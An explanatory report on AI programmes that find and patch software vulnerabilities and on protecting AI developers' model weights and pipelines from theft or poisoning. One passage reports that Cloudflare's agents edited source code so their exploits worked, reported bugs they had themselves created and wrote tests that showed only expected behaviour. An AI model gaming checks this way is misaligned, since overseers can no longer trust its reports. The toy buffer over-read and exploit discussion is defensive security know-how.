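# Cybersecurity programmes for AI: finding software vulnerabilities with AI and defending AI systems from attack

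## What the programmes protect and how success can be measured

There are two kinds of cybersecurity programme for AI. Flaw-finding programmes use AI models to search the world's software for security weaknesses and help repair them. One example is Project Glasswing, which the AI developer Anthropic began with about 50 partner organisations in April 2026. Model-security programmes defend the companies that build advanced AI from people who would steal their models or tamper with the data and software behind them. A developer's rules on who may copy a trained model are part of this work.

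Flaw-finding has grown quickly because large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, have become good at reading code. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) reports that Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone by itself, so a programme's success depends on what happens afterwards, which most published figures don't measure.

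### A flaw, an exploit and a patch

When a customer opens a bank's website, the customer's device checks the site's certificate, a digital document showing that the site belongs to the bank. Many devices rely on shared code for this check. wolfSSL, one example, runs on billions of devices, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an account of the programme's first weeks. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found an error in wolfSSL and worked out how to use the error to forge certificates. An attacker could have used a forged certificate to put up a fake bank site that looked genuine.

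The error in wolfSSL is a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner forbids. In this case, the software can be made to trust a forged certificate. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability, and here it is the forged certificate. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. wolfSSL now has a patch, but the bank's customer won't be safe until the device runs the corrected version.

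Some vulnerabilities are much harder to exploit than others. In October 2026 the developers of curl, a tool that many other programs use to transfer data, fixed a flaw that let a malicious server corrupt the memory of a computer uploading a file to it. The person who found the flaw managed to run code on the uploading computer. But an attacker must know the target's exact build and memory layout to take it over, according to the Czech news report *Curl má chybu v nahrávání dat přes HTTP/2* (Root.cz). Curl's developers expect most real attacks to end in a crash.

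### Maintainers, CVE numbers and severity

wolfSSL and curl are open-source software, which means that anyone may read the code and propose changes. A maintainer is a person who looks after such a project and accepts changes to it, often as a volunteer. Maintainers also do much of the triage, the work of checking whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious. At curl, as *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes it, they question the reporter and run the code that supposedly triggers the flaw. Only a small fraction of reports survive this. For those that do, the maintainers and the reporter agree on how serious the flaw is, and they write a first patch together.

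AI has changed how vulnerabilities are found and fixed. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) describes a seemingly endless run of reports from researchers who search code with LLMs, while maintainers on the same projects use LLM tools to write the fixes.

A confirmed flaw usually gets a numbered entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The entries are also called CVEs. The wolfSSL flaw is CVE-2026-5194, which combines a year and a serial number. Partner organisations around the world assign the numbers and publish one record per vulnerability, under the rules in the CVE Program's *About CVE*.

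People decide which flaws get a CVE number, and they can disagree. In *a CVE dispute* (2026), curl's lead developer describes a case in which the project refused a number for a reported issue. MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the catalogue, asked for the project's reasons at least three times, including on 28 May and 15 June, and ruled on 24 June that the issue was not a vulnerability. An executive quoted in IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* said that some flaws get a number almost at once while others wait weeks or months. Counts of the catalogue's entries also differ by source. For 2026, KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives 100,222 entries from the security firm VulnCheck on 13 November and 97,664 from the tracker CVE.ICU the next morning. Some maintainers also fix flaws without requesting a number.

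Severity is a rating of how much harm a vulnerability could do. Many organisations score it from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Under version 3 of that system, the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rates scores of 0.1 to 3.9 as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 or more as critical. The curl project rejects the scores and assigns only a severity word, such as "low" or "high". According to Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, the project rarely uses the higher ratings, and before October 2026 it had published only two high-severity flaws since 2021.

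A severity rating is a judgement, so it matters who makes it. Anthropic keeps three separate ratings for the flaws its models find, one each from the model, an outside security firm and the software's maintainer. A count of "high-severity" flaws therefore means little unless the reader knows whose rating it uses.

### Coordinated disclosure, day by day

Someone who finds a flaw could publish it at once and arm attackers, or keep quiet and leave the maintainer with no reason to hurry. Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise. The finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes only after a fix or a set delay, commonly 90 days. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the policy for reports sent before 2027, a report runs roughly like this:

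- Day 0: Anthropic sends the maintainer a report that a human researcher has checked, with a suggested patch where it has one.
- Day 30: if the maintainer has not answered, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.
- Day 60, say: the maintainer releases a patch. Anthropic generally holds back the full technical details for another 45 days, to day 105, so that users can update.
- Day 90: if there is still no patch, Anthropic publishes. A maintainer who is making progress may get 14 more days.

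If attackers are already using a critical flaw, the target for a fix shrinks to seven days.

Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the project warns Linux distributors, who package curl for their users, no more than seven days before a release and publishes the corrected code no more than 48 hours before it. For the flaw in file uploads, curl brought its release forward by a few weeks. Stenberg announced on 7 October that a serious fix was coming but gave no details. The fix and the explanation came out together on 14 October.

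These delays are now shrinking. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gave users 30 days to install a patch before the details were published, so a flaw patched on day 47 was published on day 77. Since 13 November 2026, Project Zero has published on day 90 whether or not the vendor has released a patch. The deadline moves to day 60 in February 2027 and to day 30 in January 2028, when a flaw patched on day 47 would be public for 17 days before the patch. Anthropic will cut its own window to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest, for reports sent from 1 January 2027, according to *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The company also concedes there that some serious flaws have passed its existing 90-day limit without publication.

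Both organisations argue that if one AI model can find a flaw, an attacker's model probably can too, so flaws no longer stay secret for three months. Silvanovich ignores severity when setting disclosure dates, because a flaw's severity does not change the chance that attackers find it, whereas Anthropic sets its dates by severity. Silvanovich has also dropped the extra time after a patch, on the ground that attackers with LLMs can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. Anthropic will still hold back details for 30 days after a patch. This second disagreement is about how fast attackers can work out flaws from patches, and neither announcement gives figures for that.

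Maintainers bear the burden of shorter deadlines. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in IT Pro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that they will eventually "burn out and give up". Since 26 October 2026, the curl project has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public from the first day because its maintainers could not keep up, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. The change covers most of its reports, since more than 90% of submissions over the last few years have rated below high severity.

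### From suspicion to a safer user

Several steps separate a model flagging a possible vulnerability from a user being protected from an attack, and a programme can do well at one step and fail at the next.

| Step | What has happened | Evidence that measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | A model has flagged a possible flaw | Programmes' own counts of candidates |
| Confirmed | Someone has reproduced the flaw and judged it real | Contests with planted flaws and laboratory tests on known ones; reviews by outside firms and maintainers |
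| New | Nobody had reported or fixed it before | Maintainers' records |
| Reported | The maintainer has the report | Programmes' own counts |
| Fixed | The project has released a patch | Public code and release notes; in contests, patches that pass the organisers' checks |
| Installed | Users run the patched version | Data on software versions in use; scans of the internet |
| Attack prevented | An attacker who would have used the flaw cannot | Attack statistics, and only indirectly |

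Contests and laboratory tests measure performance most clearly, because the organisers know where the flaws are and can count the ones a system missed. For the same reason, they cannot show that a system finds flaws nobody knew about. Programmes that scan real software can find new flaws, but nobody knows how many they overlooked.

The steps are easy to confuse. Anthropic reports a true-positive rate, the share of checked findings that outside firms judged real. This rate includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer will probably never fix, so it is a poor measure of how many findings are new, though a fair measure of how many are confirmed. Anthropic also sends some reports to maintainers without an outside check. In November 2026 the company lowered its count of reported flaws after finding that many were duplicates of its other findings.

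The gap between "fixed" and "installed" is wider. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, notes that a patch often passes from one company to another before it reaches a device, and that the user is protected from the flaw only once the update is installed. A recent flaw in Linux, which runs much of the internet, shows the delay. An Anthropic researcher reported the flaw, and the main Linux project released a four-line fix by mid-October 2026. On 31 October two large distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their versions as vulnerable, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), and Hutchins was already seeing what looked like strangers scanning the internet for machines with the flaw. Administrators could protect themselves by switching off the affected feature, so counts of installed patches can also understate how many people are safe.

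Preventing an attack is the step that matters and the hardest to observe, because an attack that never happened leaves no record. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws that it has confirmed attackers used, but NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* cautions that evidence of an attack often surfaces months later. A steady number of exploited flaws could mean that patches arrived in time or, equally, that attackers would never have used most of the flaws that AI found.

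### What a thief wants from an AI developer

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Developers spend heavily on chips, data and skilled staff to produce them, and anyone who copies them has the model. A thief can run the copy on other machines, where the developer cannot recall it, monitor its use, refuse requests or close accounts. With some further training, the thief can also make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

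The AI pipeline around the weights consists of the data, code, software packages, machines and people involved in training a model and serving it to users. An intruder in the pipeline may want to steal the weights or alter something. Poisoned training data or a doctored software package could change how a model behaves while the developer still believes it is sound.

Protections against theft also pass through stages. For example, a company might have a rule that no single employee may copy a model's weights off its servers. At first the rule exists only on paper, perhaps as part of a promise to meet one of the security levels that the research institute RAND has defined. It is in place once the servers block such copying, and it has been tested once skilled people hired to break it have tried. It holds when a real attacker with time and money tries and fails.

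Company reports mostly provide evidence about the first of these stages, and audits can provide it about the second. Experiments and hired attackers supply evidence about the third. Expert threat analysis is useful for planning, but it predicts who would get through and does not measure it. Public evidence about the last stage consists mainly of incidents, and it overrepresents failures because repelled attacks rarely make the news. A lack of reported thefts is also weak evidence of security, since copying weights leaves the originals in place and a developer might not notice.

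### Why the two kinds of programme belong together

A model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities is worth stealing. In May 2026, Anthropic said it had not released models of Mythos Preview's class to the public because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Restricting such a model to chosen partners works only as long as its weights stay secure.

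In October 2026 OpenAI ran an unreleased model against Linux and obtained 948 working exploits for about $1,279 each, by its own figures. Each exploit gives someone with an ordinary account on a machine full control of it. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, has historically paid $20,000 for such an exploit, according to Hackaday. An attacker would still need initial access to the machine. Someone who stole the weights of such a model would pay only for the computing needed to find exploits.

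AI developers in turn depend on the software that these programmes scan. By May 2026, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which it said underpin much of its own infrastructure. A flaw in one of them could help an intruder reach the model weights, and a patch protects an AI developer only if the developer installs it.

A flaw-finding programme also builds up a list of real, unfixed flaws that is worth stealing. Anthropic says that it and its partners have confirmed many more flaws than they have had the capacity to report. Until Anthropic has told the maintainer about a flaw, its public ledger shows only a date and a cryptographic fingerprint for that finding. These are enough to prove later what the company knew and when, but are of no use to an attacker. The company has to defend the machines that hold the full descriptions, as well as the model weights.

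## How an AI system finds, confirms and fixes a software flaw

An AI system that looks for software flaws follows much the same steps as a human researcher. It maps the program, picks the parts most exposed to attackers, reads them until something looks wrong and runs the program on a test input to check whether the flaw is real. It then merges duplicate findings, rates how serious each one is, and writes and tests a patch.

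To find, confirm and fix a software flaw, an AI model needs a harness, which is the software around it that supplies the code, tools, instructions and checks. A harness can be very simple. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that consists of an isolated machine holding the program and its source code, plus a prompt that essentially asks the model to find a vulnerability. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, started with about 450 lines of instructions that it ran on one repository, the store that holds a project's code and history.

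Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) explains why a single model run was not enough for the company's engineers. After about an hour, the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can hold at once, was full, and the model lost track of flaws it had found earlier. If the run crashed, the engineers had to start over. A single run also found only about half the bugs that several runs found together, and mostly the simpler ones.

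Cloudflare now divides the work among hundreds of agents, which are copies of a model that can use tools. Each agent gets one narrow task that fills less than a quarter of its context window. An ordinary program hands out the tasks, and a database saves each finding as it arrives, so a crash loses only the task in progress. Cloudflare's engineers recommend that beginners start with just three stages (mapping, hunting and validating) and add another only when its absence slows the work down.

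### Choosing where to look

A large program can have thousands of files, many of which cannot contain a serious flaw. Anthropic's researchers have the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain one. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while a file that reads raw data from the internet or checks users' logins might get a 5. Each agent takes a different file, starting with the highest-rated, which makes it less likely that hundreds of agents report the same bug.

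Cloudflare's harness divides the work by type of attack as well. Three agents study the repository, describe its structure and write a threat model, which sets out who might attack the software and how. They start from about ten standard types of attack and can add types specific to the project. Each hunting agent then takes one type. Other agents look for combinations of code area and attack type that have had little attention and create new tasks to cover them.

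When the code is divided like this, the search can miss some flaws that lie between the parts. One program may pass on data unchecked because its developers assumed another program had already checked it. Cloudflare therefore has an agent trace flaws outward, using a map of which repositories depend on which. If an outsider's input can reach the flaw through another program, the agent starts a new search there.

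### Reading the code and forming a suspicion

In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues described three ways an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had identified possible flaws. In Ghostscript, which processes PDF files, the model read the project's history, found an old security fix and looked for places where the same mistake remained. In OpenSC, a smart-card tool, it searched for commands that programmers often misuse. In CGIF, a library for GIF images, it found that the code relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original, which is nearly always true but can fail with GIF's compression method.

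A toy example shows what such a suspicion looks like. Suppose a chat program receives each user's name in a short message. The first byte gives the number of letters in the name, and the letters follow. This function, in the programming language C, copies the name into a reply:

```c
void copy_name(const unsigned char *msg, size_t msg_len, char out[256])
{
    out[0] = '\0';             /* start with an empty name */
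    size_t n = msg[0];         /* length the sender claims */
    memcpy(out, msg + 1, n);   /* copy n bytes */
    out[n] = '\0';             /* mark the end of the name */
}
```

Here `msg` is the message and `msg_len` is the number of bytes that arrived. The function uses the length the sender claims and never compares it with `msg_len`. A valid message might contain the number 3 and "Ann". If a message contains 200 and "Ann", the function copies the three letters and then the next 197 bytes in the computer's memory, which might hold another user's data. The reply has room for any length that one byte can express, so the function doesn't write past the end of the reply.

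An agent that reads this code should suspect that a false length makes the function read too far. The agent can test this with the four-byte message containing 200 and "Ann".

### Running the test input

The program may not crash on that message. Often the neighbouring memory is readable, so the function copies it and carries on. Researchers therefore run the program under a checker such as AddressSanitizer, which a developer switches on when turning source code into a runnable program. AddressSanitizer adds a check before memory accesses and surrounds each block of memory with a forbidden zone. When the program touches a forbidden zone, the checker stops it and prints a report. For the toy function, a shortened report would look like this:

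```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow
READ of size 200
    #0 memcpy
    #1 copy_name  name.c:5
0 bytes after 4-byte region
```

The program tried to read 200 bytes from a block that holds 4, and the first forbidden byte came directly after the block. The instruction responsible is on line 5. The errors AddressSanitizer reports are almost always real. Carlini and colleagues found no false positives when they used it on the video library FFmpeg. It misses some errors, for instance when an access jumps over a forbidden zone into another valid block.

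A failing test is evidence of a flaw only if the test is fair. Cloudflare's agents sometimes edited the source code to make their exploits work, then reported the bugs they had created. They also wrote tests that showed only expected behaviour, such as that a command for running programs runs programs. Cloudflare now runs each test against the original code. Before filing a finding, an agent must also state who the attacker is and which boundary the attack crosses.

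Cloudflare treats a finding without a working test as false. This rule can discard real flaws, since a test may fail only because the agent lacks the right equipment. Agents can log a request for what is missing, and a person can supply it so the task runs again. One agent asked for a virtual machine running the FreeBSD operating system to confirm a flaw.

### Why memory errors are easier to confirm than logic errors

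A C program must not read outside the memory it has reserved, and the toy flaw breaks this rule. Because the rule is the same for every C program, AddressSanitizer can enforce it without any information about the program's purpose. A logic error breaks a rule specific to one program, which usually keeps running with no sign of an error.

OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) gives the example of a website that checks a redirect address against a pattern of approved addresses, then decodes it and sends the visitor there. Because the website checks the address before decoding it, an encoded address might pass the check and then decode to one that isn't approved. The flaw doesn't cause a crash, so to recognise it, a checker would need to know that the site's owner wanted visitors sent only to approved addresses. Express, a framework for building websites, had a flaw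 of this kind (CVE-2024-29041).

Anthropic's researchers have concentrated on memory errors, partly because these are easy to verify. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 bugs they sent to the makers of the Firefox browser were genuine. But in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) count 22 vulnerabilities from the same work and acknowledge that some of the 112 reports had no bearing on security. AddressSanitizer had confirmed that Firefox malfunctioned, but people still had to decide whether an attacker could benefit. A perfect record on memory errors is also weak evidence of how often the same model would be right about logic errors, for which no such checker exists.

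### What fuzzing and static analysis catch and miss

Before language models could read code well, security teams had two main automatic methods for finding software flaws. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. Rule-based static analysis, often called SAST (static application security testing), searches source code for known patterns without running it.

| Method | Good at finding | Often misses |
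|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Crashes that small random changes to an input can set off | Flaws that need a precise series of steps; logic errors that cause no crash |
| Rule-based static analysis | Exposed passwords, outdated encryption, unchecked input that reaches a dangerous command | Checks that exist but don't work; flaws in who may do what |
| Reading and testing by an AI model | Flaws that depend on what the code is meant to do or on how several parts fit together | A changing share of flaws on each run; flaws that the agent cannot reproduce |

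A fuzzer would find the toy flaw quickly, because changing one byte of an honest message is enough to trigger it. The fuzzer would also provide the input that reproduces the crash. Fuzzing does badly when only a rare combination of conditions triggers a flaw. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues point out that even tests that ran every line and branch of CGIF's code could have missed its flaw, because triggering it takes a very specific sequence of operations.

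Mythos Preview found another such case in FFmpeg. The video format H.264 divides each frame into numbered slices, and FFmpeg's table of slices uses the number 65,535 to mark a position that belongs to no slice. Ordinary frames have a handful of slices, but in a frame built with 65,536, one slice has the number 65,535. The decoder then treats an empty position as part of that slice and writes outside its memory. The vulnerability dates from 2010, and years of heavy fuzzing had not exposed it. Carlini and colleagues believe it would be hard to exploit.

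Static analysis traces data from a source, such as a web form, to a sink, a command where bad data can do harm. It raises an alarm when the data reaches the sink without passing through a check. In the website example, a static analyser can detect the check, but usually can't determine whether it still holds after the decoding. OpenAI's Codex Security tool therefore starts from the code and its purpose instead of a list of static analysis alarms. One reason OpenAI gives is that such a list would draw the agent towards places where another tool had already looked. OpenAI sells the AI tool, so it has an interest in making this case, though it also recommends static analysis for enforcing coding standards and catching known patterns. Cloudflare also reports that its engineers connected the static analyser Semgrep to their hunting agents, but the agents never called it in a month of runs.

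AI agents use the older methods as tools. Codex Security isolates a short piece of code, such as the steps that transform one input, and writes a small fuzzer for it. It can also run a solver, a program that works out whether any input could satisfy a given set of conditions.

The older methods are still useful for routine checks. A full scan by Cloudflare's agents can take hours, and the longest took just over 14. The company runs these scans occasionally to clear a backlog and recommends smaller, cheaper tools for checking each code change.

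### The arithmetic of false alarms

Flaws are rare, so a system that seldom makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 20 of which contain a flaw, and a model detects 80% of the flawed functions but wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. The model finds 16 real flaws and raises about 100 false alarms, so only 16 of its roughly 116 findings are real.

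Statisticians call this share precision. The programmes report it as their true-positive rate.

precision = real findings ÷ (real findings + false findings)

In a hypothetical additional step, the system tries to reproduce each finding and keeps 90% of the real findings and 2% of the false ones.

| Illustrative stage | Real | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading the code | 16 | about 100 | 14% |
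| After reproduction | 14.4 | about 2 | 88% |

The maintainer now receives about 16 reports instead of 116, and most of them are correct. But the system finds 72% of the flaws instead of 80%, because some real ones fail to reproduce.

Precision also falls as maintainers fix a program's flaws. If they fix 15 of the 20 flaws and the same model reads the code again, it finds 4 real flaws among roughly 104 alarms, so its precision before reproduction drops to about 4%. Precision on neglected code is therefore a poor guide to precision on code that others have already searched.

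In a search of its own systems, OpenAI reproduced 19.5% of its findings on running software, and the false-positive rate after this step was 0.81%, according to its *The defender's window is closing*. OpenAI doesn't explain how it established which findings were false. The other four-fifths were not all false alarms, because missing software or wrong settings could stop a test from running properly. OpenAI had to learn to distinguish these cases from real failures to reproduce.

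Precision doesn't count the flaws that a system misses. Cloudflare declines to estimate how many its system misses, but it checks whether repeat runs find new flaws, and they do.

### Second opinions, duplicates and severity

After a flaw is reproduced, Cloudflare uses ordinary code to check that the files named in the finding exist and that the test and proposed patch can be parsed as code. A separate agent then tries to disprove the finding. This agent cannot file new findings, and the agent that found the flaw takes no part in the verdict. Cloudflare uses a different model for the next round of checks, on the theory that two models won't make the same mistakes. This is plausible, but models trained on similar code could still do so. Anthropic's simpler harness gives the report to a fresh copy of the same model and asks whether the bug is real and interesting, which removes bugs that are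 real but affect almost nobody.

Removing duplicates is hard because two agents may describe the same mistake in different words and point to different files. Comparing every pair of findings also takes a lot of computation, about 96 million comparisons for Cloudflare's store of 13,841 findings. Ordinary code therefore draws up a short list of findings that share files, functions or unusual words, and an agent decides whether a single fix would close several of them. At OpenAI, agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates, and the company stopped sending findings to its engineering teams until it had improved duplicate removal.

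The severity of a flaw depends partly on where the software runs. The toy function would be a serious problem in a public chat service and a minor one in a program that only reads files its owner made. Cloudflare has an agent check how each service is set up and whether an outsider's input can reach the flaw. This separates flaws that attackers could exploit now from real flaws that they can't currently reach.

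Models can rate severity inconsistently. OpenAI found that its agents' ratings changed with the instructions they received, so it fixed the wording and recorded human reviewers' ratings for comparison. Anthropic reports that outside experts who reviewed 198 reports by hand gave the same rating as the model 89% of the time and came within one level 98% of the time. But Anthropic pays these experts, and it sends them the bugs it considers most severe, so the figures may not hold for less severe bugs.

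### A patch that hides the crash and a patch that cures it

Suppose an agent now tries to fix the toy function. It knows that a claimed length of 200 causes the crash, and it adds one line before the copying:

```c
if (n > 64) return;   /* too long to be a name */
```

The test message no longer causes an error, because the function stops before copying anything. If the chat program's existing tests all use short names, they also pass. But the flaw is still there, because a message that gives the name's length as 50 letters and contains only "Ann" makes the function read 47 bytes too far.

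A better patch compares the claimed length with what arrived. These lines replace the one that sets `n`:

```c
if (msg_len == 0) return;      /* nothing arrived */
size_t n = msg[0];
if (n > msg_len - 1) return;   /* claims more than arrived */
```

The first line handles an empty message, which has no length byte to read. The original code and the first patch also mishandle that input.

| Message | Original | First patch | Better patch |
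|---|---|---|---|
| 3, then "Ann" | Copies the name | Copies the name | Copies the name |
| 200, then "Ann" | Reads too far | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| 50, then "Ann" | Reads too far | Reads too far | Rejects it |
| 70, then a 70-letter name | Copies the name | Wrongly rejects it | Copies the name |
| Empty message | Reads too far | Reads too far | Rejects it |

Testing only the first two messages doesn't distinguish between the patches, and many automatic checks do little more than this. Cloudflare's repair agent, for example, tests for the flaw before and after the patch and checks that the result changes from fail to pass. If the test still fails, or the patch breaks another part of the program, the change is blocked. The first patch would get through unless the tests included a variant such as the message that claims 50 letters. As a last safeguard, a person must review the patch before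 it enters the code.

### Why a patch can pass every test and still be wrong

Test suites mostly check that a program does its ordinary work, and a crash test checks one harmful input, so a wrong patch can pass both. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) show this in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* with a real flaw in PHP, a language for building websites. PHP's `range()` function makes a list of the values between two end points. When one end point was a number and the other an empty list, PHP treated a non-text value as text and crashed.

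The flaw could plausibly be patched in two ways. PHP's developers corrected the condition that sorted the values into text and numbers. A more defensive patch would leave that condition alone and raise an error just before the crash if either value is not text. Both patches prevent the crash and pass PHP's older tests. But PHP is supposed to accept a number together with a numeral written as text, as in `range(9.9, '0')`, and convert the text. The defensive patch would reject such calls and break programs that rely on them.

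| Check | Question it answers | Defensive PHP patch |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Does the program still compile? | Passes |
| Crash test | Does the known input still cause a crash? | Passes |
| Existing test suite | Does everything the old tests cover still work? | Passes |
| Test that the developers wrote with their own fix | Does the program behave as they intended on similar inputs? | Fails |

The last check is rarely possible on a new flaw, because the developers haven't written their fix yet. Researchers can use it to measure the problem on old flaws, and Le and colleagues found that about a third of one recent model's crash-stopping patches failed it. Some of those patches may have been acceptable alternatives, since a developer's test reflects one team's idea of the right behaviour.

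A patch can also keep the program working as it should but leave the flaw open, like the toy patch with its limit of 64. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026), a small study of Java flaws, found this in about a tenth of patches from a model that had one attempt at each and no tools to test its work. Comparing a patch with the human fix doesn't reliably show whether the flaw is closed, since two patches can look different and do the same thing, or look alike and differ in the one condition that matters. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) rejects such comparisons for this reason and relies on tests that try to trigger the flaw.

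### How CodeMender, Claude Security and Defense Factory check patches

Entrants in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, had to automate the whole process, but Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have a person review the patch. The three companies run different automatic checks before that review.

Google's CodeMender first tries to find the cause of a crash, which may be far from where the program failed. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a crash report that pointed to a memory overflow, when the actual mistake was in how the program tracked nested elements while reading an XML file, a common format for structured data. CodeMender's agent found the mistake with a debugger and a code search tool, and the final patch changed only a few lines.

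CodeMender has several ways to test the result. Differential testing runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares the outputs. On the toy function, it would reveal the flaw in the first patch if the inputs included a legitimate 70-letter name. A difference isn't always a mistake, because a patch has to change what happens on harmful inputs. CodeMender also uses fuzzing, and a language model reviews the differences between the old and new code. Another model can judge whether a changed function still does the same job, and if it finds that the function doesn't, the agent revises the patch. This check is limited because the model only reads the code. *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark for patching real vulnerabilities, runs tests instead.

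Popa and Flynn also use CodeMender to rewrite code before anyone has found a particular flaw in it. In the image library libwebp, the agent added notes that make the compiler insert a size check wherever the program uses certain blocks of memory. In the toy function, a check like this would stop the copying at the end of the message, whatever length the sender claimed. The program might still halt, but the reply would no longer leak data from the program's memory.

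Claude Security is Anthropic's product for companies that want to scan their own code. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026), the system independently re-examines each finding, then reports how confident it is, how severe the flaw is and how to reproduce it. It also writes instructions for a patch, which the customer opens and works through in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Most of the checking that Anthropic describes applies to the findings rather than the patches, so catching a wrong patch depends heavily on the customer's own review.

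In separate research, Anthropic staff built two automatic checks for patches. One tries to trigger the original bug again, and the other runs the program's test suite. The toy patch with the limit of 64 could pass both. Ben Asher and colleagues write that these checks greatly improve the agent's patches, but they treat passing both as the minimum for a plausible patch, not a guarantee that it is ready to use.

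OpenAI's Defense Factory, which began as an effort to secure the company's own systems, goes further in testing variants. Each run gets a new, isolated copy of the software so that leftovers from an earlier run can't affect the result. OpenAI's *Fix and verify security findings* lists the checks rerun during verification: the original test of the flaw, new tests for the patch, checks of legitimate behaviour, attempts to bypass the patch with similar attacks, and the project's own tests. A bypass attempt using the message that claims 50 letters would show that the toy patch is faulty, and a check of legitimate behaviour using the 70-letter name could show it too.

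The repair instructions, in a copy on the software site Tessl, require the agent to search for one similar route that still reaches the flaw and one ordinary input that the software accepted before the patch but now rejects. A new agent, which can read the code but not change it, then reviews the patch. Engineers also review and test the patch before accepting it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes*.

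None of the three companies reports what share of wrong patches its checks catch. OpenAI says it later withdrew 0.53% of its fixes. But engineers usually withdraw a fix because it visibly broke something, so this figure would not include patches that cause no visible problems but leave the flaw open.

OpenAI also found that some patches its engineers had accepted were not yet running on all of its machines. The *Defense Factory playbook* therefore includes a final test in which an agent tries to reproduce the original flaw on the live system after the patch is deployed. OpenAI says the connection that would run this test automatically is still only a proposal.

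## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: a contest with planted flaws

The AI Cyber Challenge was a contest to build systems that find and patch software vulnerabilities without human help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to August 2025 with ARPA-H, a government agency for health research. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs so they could count both the flaws the systems found and the ones the systems missed.

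The contestants built cyber reasoning systems, which work on their own once a run starts. Of the 42 teams that entered, seven got through a semifinal in August 2024, and DARPA (2024) awarded each $2 million. The final lasted about 143 hours. Its rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the New York security firm that came second. The systems also had no internet access except to approved AI models and the resources needed to build the systems, according to the winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025).

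Much of what is known about the final beyond the scores comes from *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a systematic analysis based on the seven systems' code and the organisers' records. Many of its authors belonged to the winning team, and others worked for Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the contest. They had excellent access to the data but were partly judging their own work.

### The tasks and the planted flaws

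The final had 48 scored tasks, drawn from 24 software projects written in C and Java. The organisers chose software that critical infrastructure or health care depends on, including curl, the network analyser Wireshark and the document library PDFBox. The smallest project had 16,000 lines of code and the largest 4.9 million. In 16 tasks, a system had 12 hours to search a whole project. In the other 32, it had six hours to find flaws introduced by a proposed change to a project. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models.

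The organisers wrote most of the 63 planted flaws by hand, using past vulnerabilities as inspiration. Old flaws and their fixes might have been in an AI model's training data, so the organisers didn't simply reuse them. For one curl task, which curl's lead developer describes in *AIxCC curl details* (2025), they wrote a whole new protocol handler, the part of the program that deals with one way of transferring data.

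Planting flaws makes it possible to calculate a detection rate, which a search of ordinary software cannot give:

detection rate = planted flaws found ÷ planted flaws present

Researchers can also take each missed flaw and work out what went wrong.

The rate may not carry over to natural flaws, because planted ones may be easier to find. All the projects used the format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software. Projects that had used the service for years should already have fixed many of the natural flaws that fuzzers can find, but no fuzzer had been run on the newly planted ones. Some planted flaws were also artificial, such as backdoors marked with the word "flag". The code changes that contained planted flaws were short, between 163 and 1,407 lines, which narrowed down where a system had to look.

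The organisers also supplied test drivers, small programs that pass an input to one part of a project. Five additional tasks had no drivers, and the organisers did not score them. Outside the contest, a person or another tool often has to write the drivers first.

### How the scoring worked

Systems could earn points in four ways:

| Submission | Points | What the system had to provide |
|---|---|---|
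| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 | An input that makes the program crash or otherwise misbehave |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | A change that removes the flaw and keeps the program working |
| Assessment | 0.5 to 1 | A verdict on whether a static analyser's warning is real |
| Bundle | −7 to 7 | A correct grouping of the submissions that concern the same flaw |

The points for a proof, patch or assessment fell from the full amount at the start of a task to half at the deadline. A good patch was worth far more than its own 6 points, because a team could pair it with a proof and also earn points for the bundle.

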